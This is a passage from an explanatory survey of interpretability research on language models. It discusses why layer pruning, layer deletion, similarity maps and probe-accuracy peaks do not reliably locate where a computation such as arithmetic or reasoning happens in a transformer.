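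When a pruned model stops writing the correct answer, it often still ranks that answer near the top. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in multiple-choice and written form, before and after setting half its weights to zero. On questions where the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. A token ranked third overall can still rank first among four options. Written accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance of finding the right answer among ten sampled attempts hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. The study pruned weights, so it is only indirect evidence about deleted layers, but it suggests that a large loss in written accuracy need not mean that the removed part stored the answer.

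### Other explanations for a reasoning layer

A layer isn't necessarily specialized for reasoning just because a model repeatedly loses much of its accuracy on reasoning problems without it. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that accuracy on two mathematics tests depended heavily on layer 23 in Qwen models and layers 15 and 18 in Llama models, before and after further training. That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show what the layers do.

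Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on a much simpler task, 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle sharply reduced accuracy, and the same layers tended to matter on the word problems in GSM8K. So at least some of the loss on word problems comes from failed arithmetic rather than failed reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 also caused a sharp rise in unbalanced parentheses in code. Someone who had tested only mathematics or only code might therefore call it a mathematics layer or a bracket-matching layer.

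Other evidence counts against the idea that harder reasoning uses deeper layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found no evidence that they use more depth on questions with more steps. Skipping layers in the second half had a much smaller effect on later computations and predictions than skipping earlier ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that the depth a model effectively uses stays about the same as tasks get harder. These findings are compatible with large losses on GSM8K if small prediction errors accumulate as the model writes.

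### Why blocks and probe peaks do not locate a computation

People sometimes use similarity maps to divide a network into stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is above 95%. But a layer can meet that threshold while adding an update at right angles to the stream that is almost a third as long as the stream, so an "idle" layer could still perform a computation that the task needs.

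The edges of a block are no better a guide, since they can depend on a few extreme inputs. Nguyen and colleagues greatly weakened the blocks in their image networks just by randomly altering colours during training. A block shows the range of layers over which the largest patterns in the activations stay the same, but the computation of interest may involve much smaller patterns.

A probe's accuracy peaks where information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model computes it. An earlier layer may have computed the answer in a form that is harder to read, or attention may have copied it from another token. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers often give the best features for classifying text, but this doesn't mean that those layers compute the features. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) studied how language models represent the size of numbers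 and found the clearest geometry at layer 23. Altering the activations there changed the model's comparisons between numbers hardly more than a random change did (0.011 against 0.009 in probability).

Probe accuracy often has no single peak. In one of Jiang's small networks, two layers tied at perfect accuracy, and the random seed decided which one counted as best. Deleting the probe's direction at one of these layers removed 12% to 14% of the network's advantage over guessing, while deleting it at the other removed none. Jiang therefore names the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum. In larger models trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate at one depth and deletion did the most damage at another. For Pythia-160M, the probe did best at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. Such deletions have the weakness that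 Jiang identified, so they don't reliably show that the computation happens at layer 7 either.

Better evidence would come from following the information through one layer's update. The information should be hard to decode from any token before the layer and easy to decode after it. Removing the layer should make the information disappear from later layers, and copying only that layer's update from one input to another should change the second input's answer to match the first's. If the information reappears in later layers, or if several layers each supply part of it, the computation has no single location.
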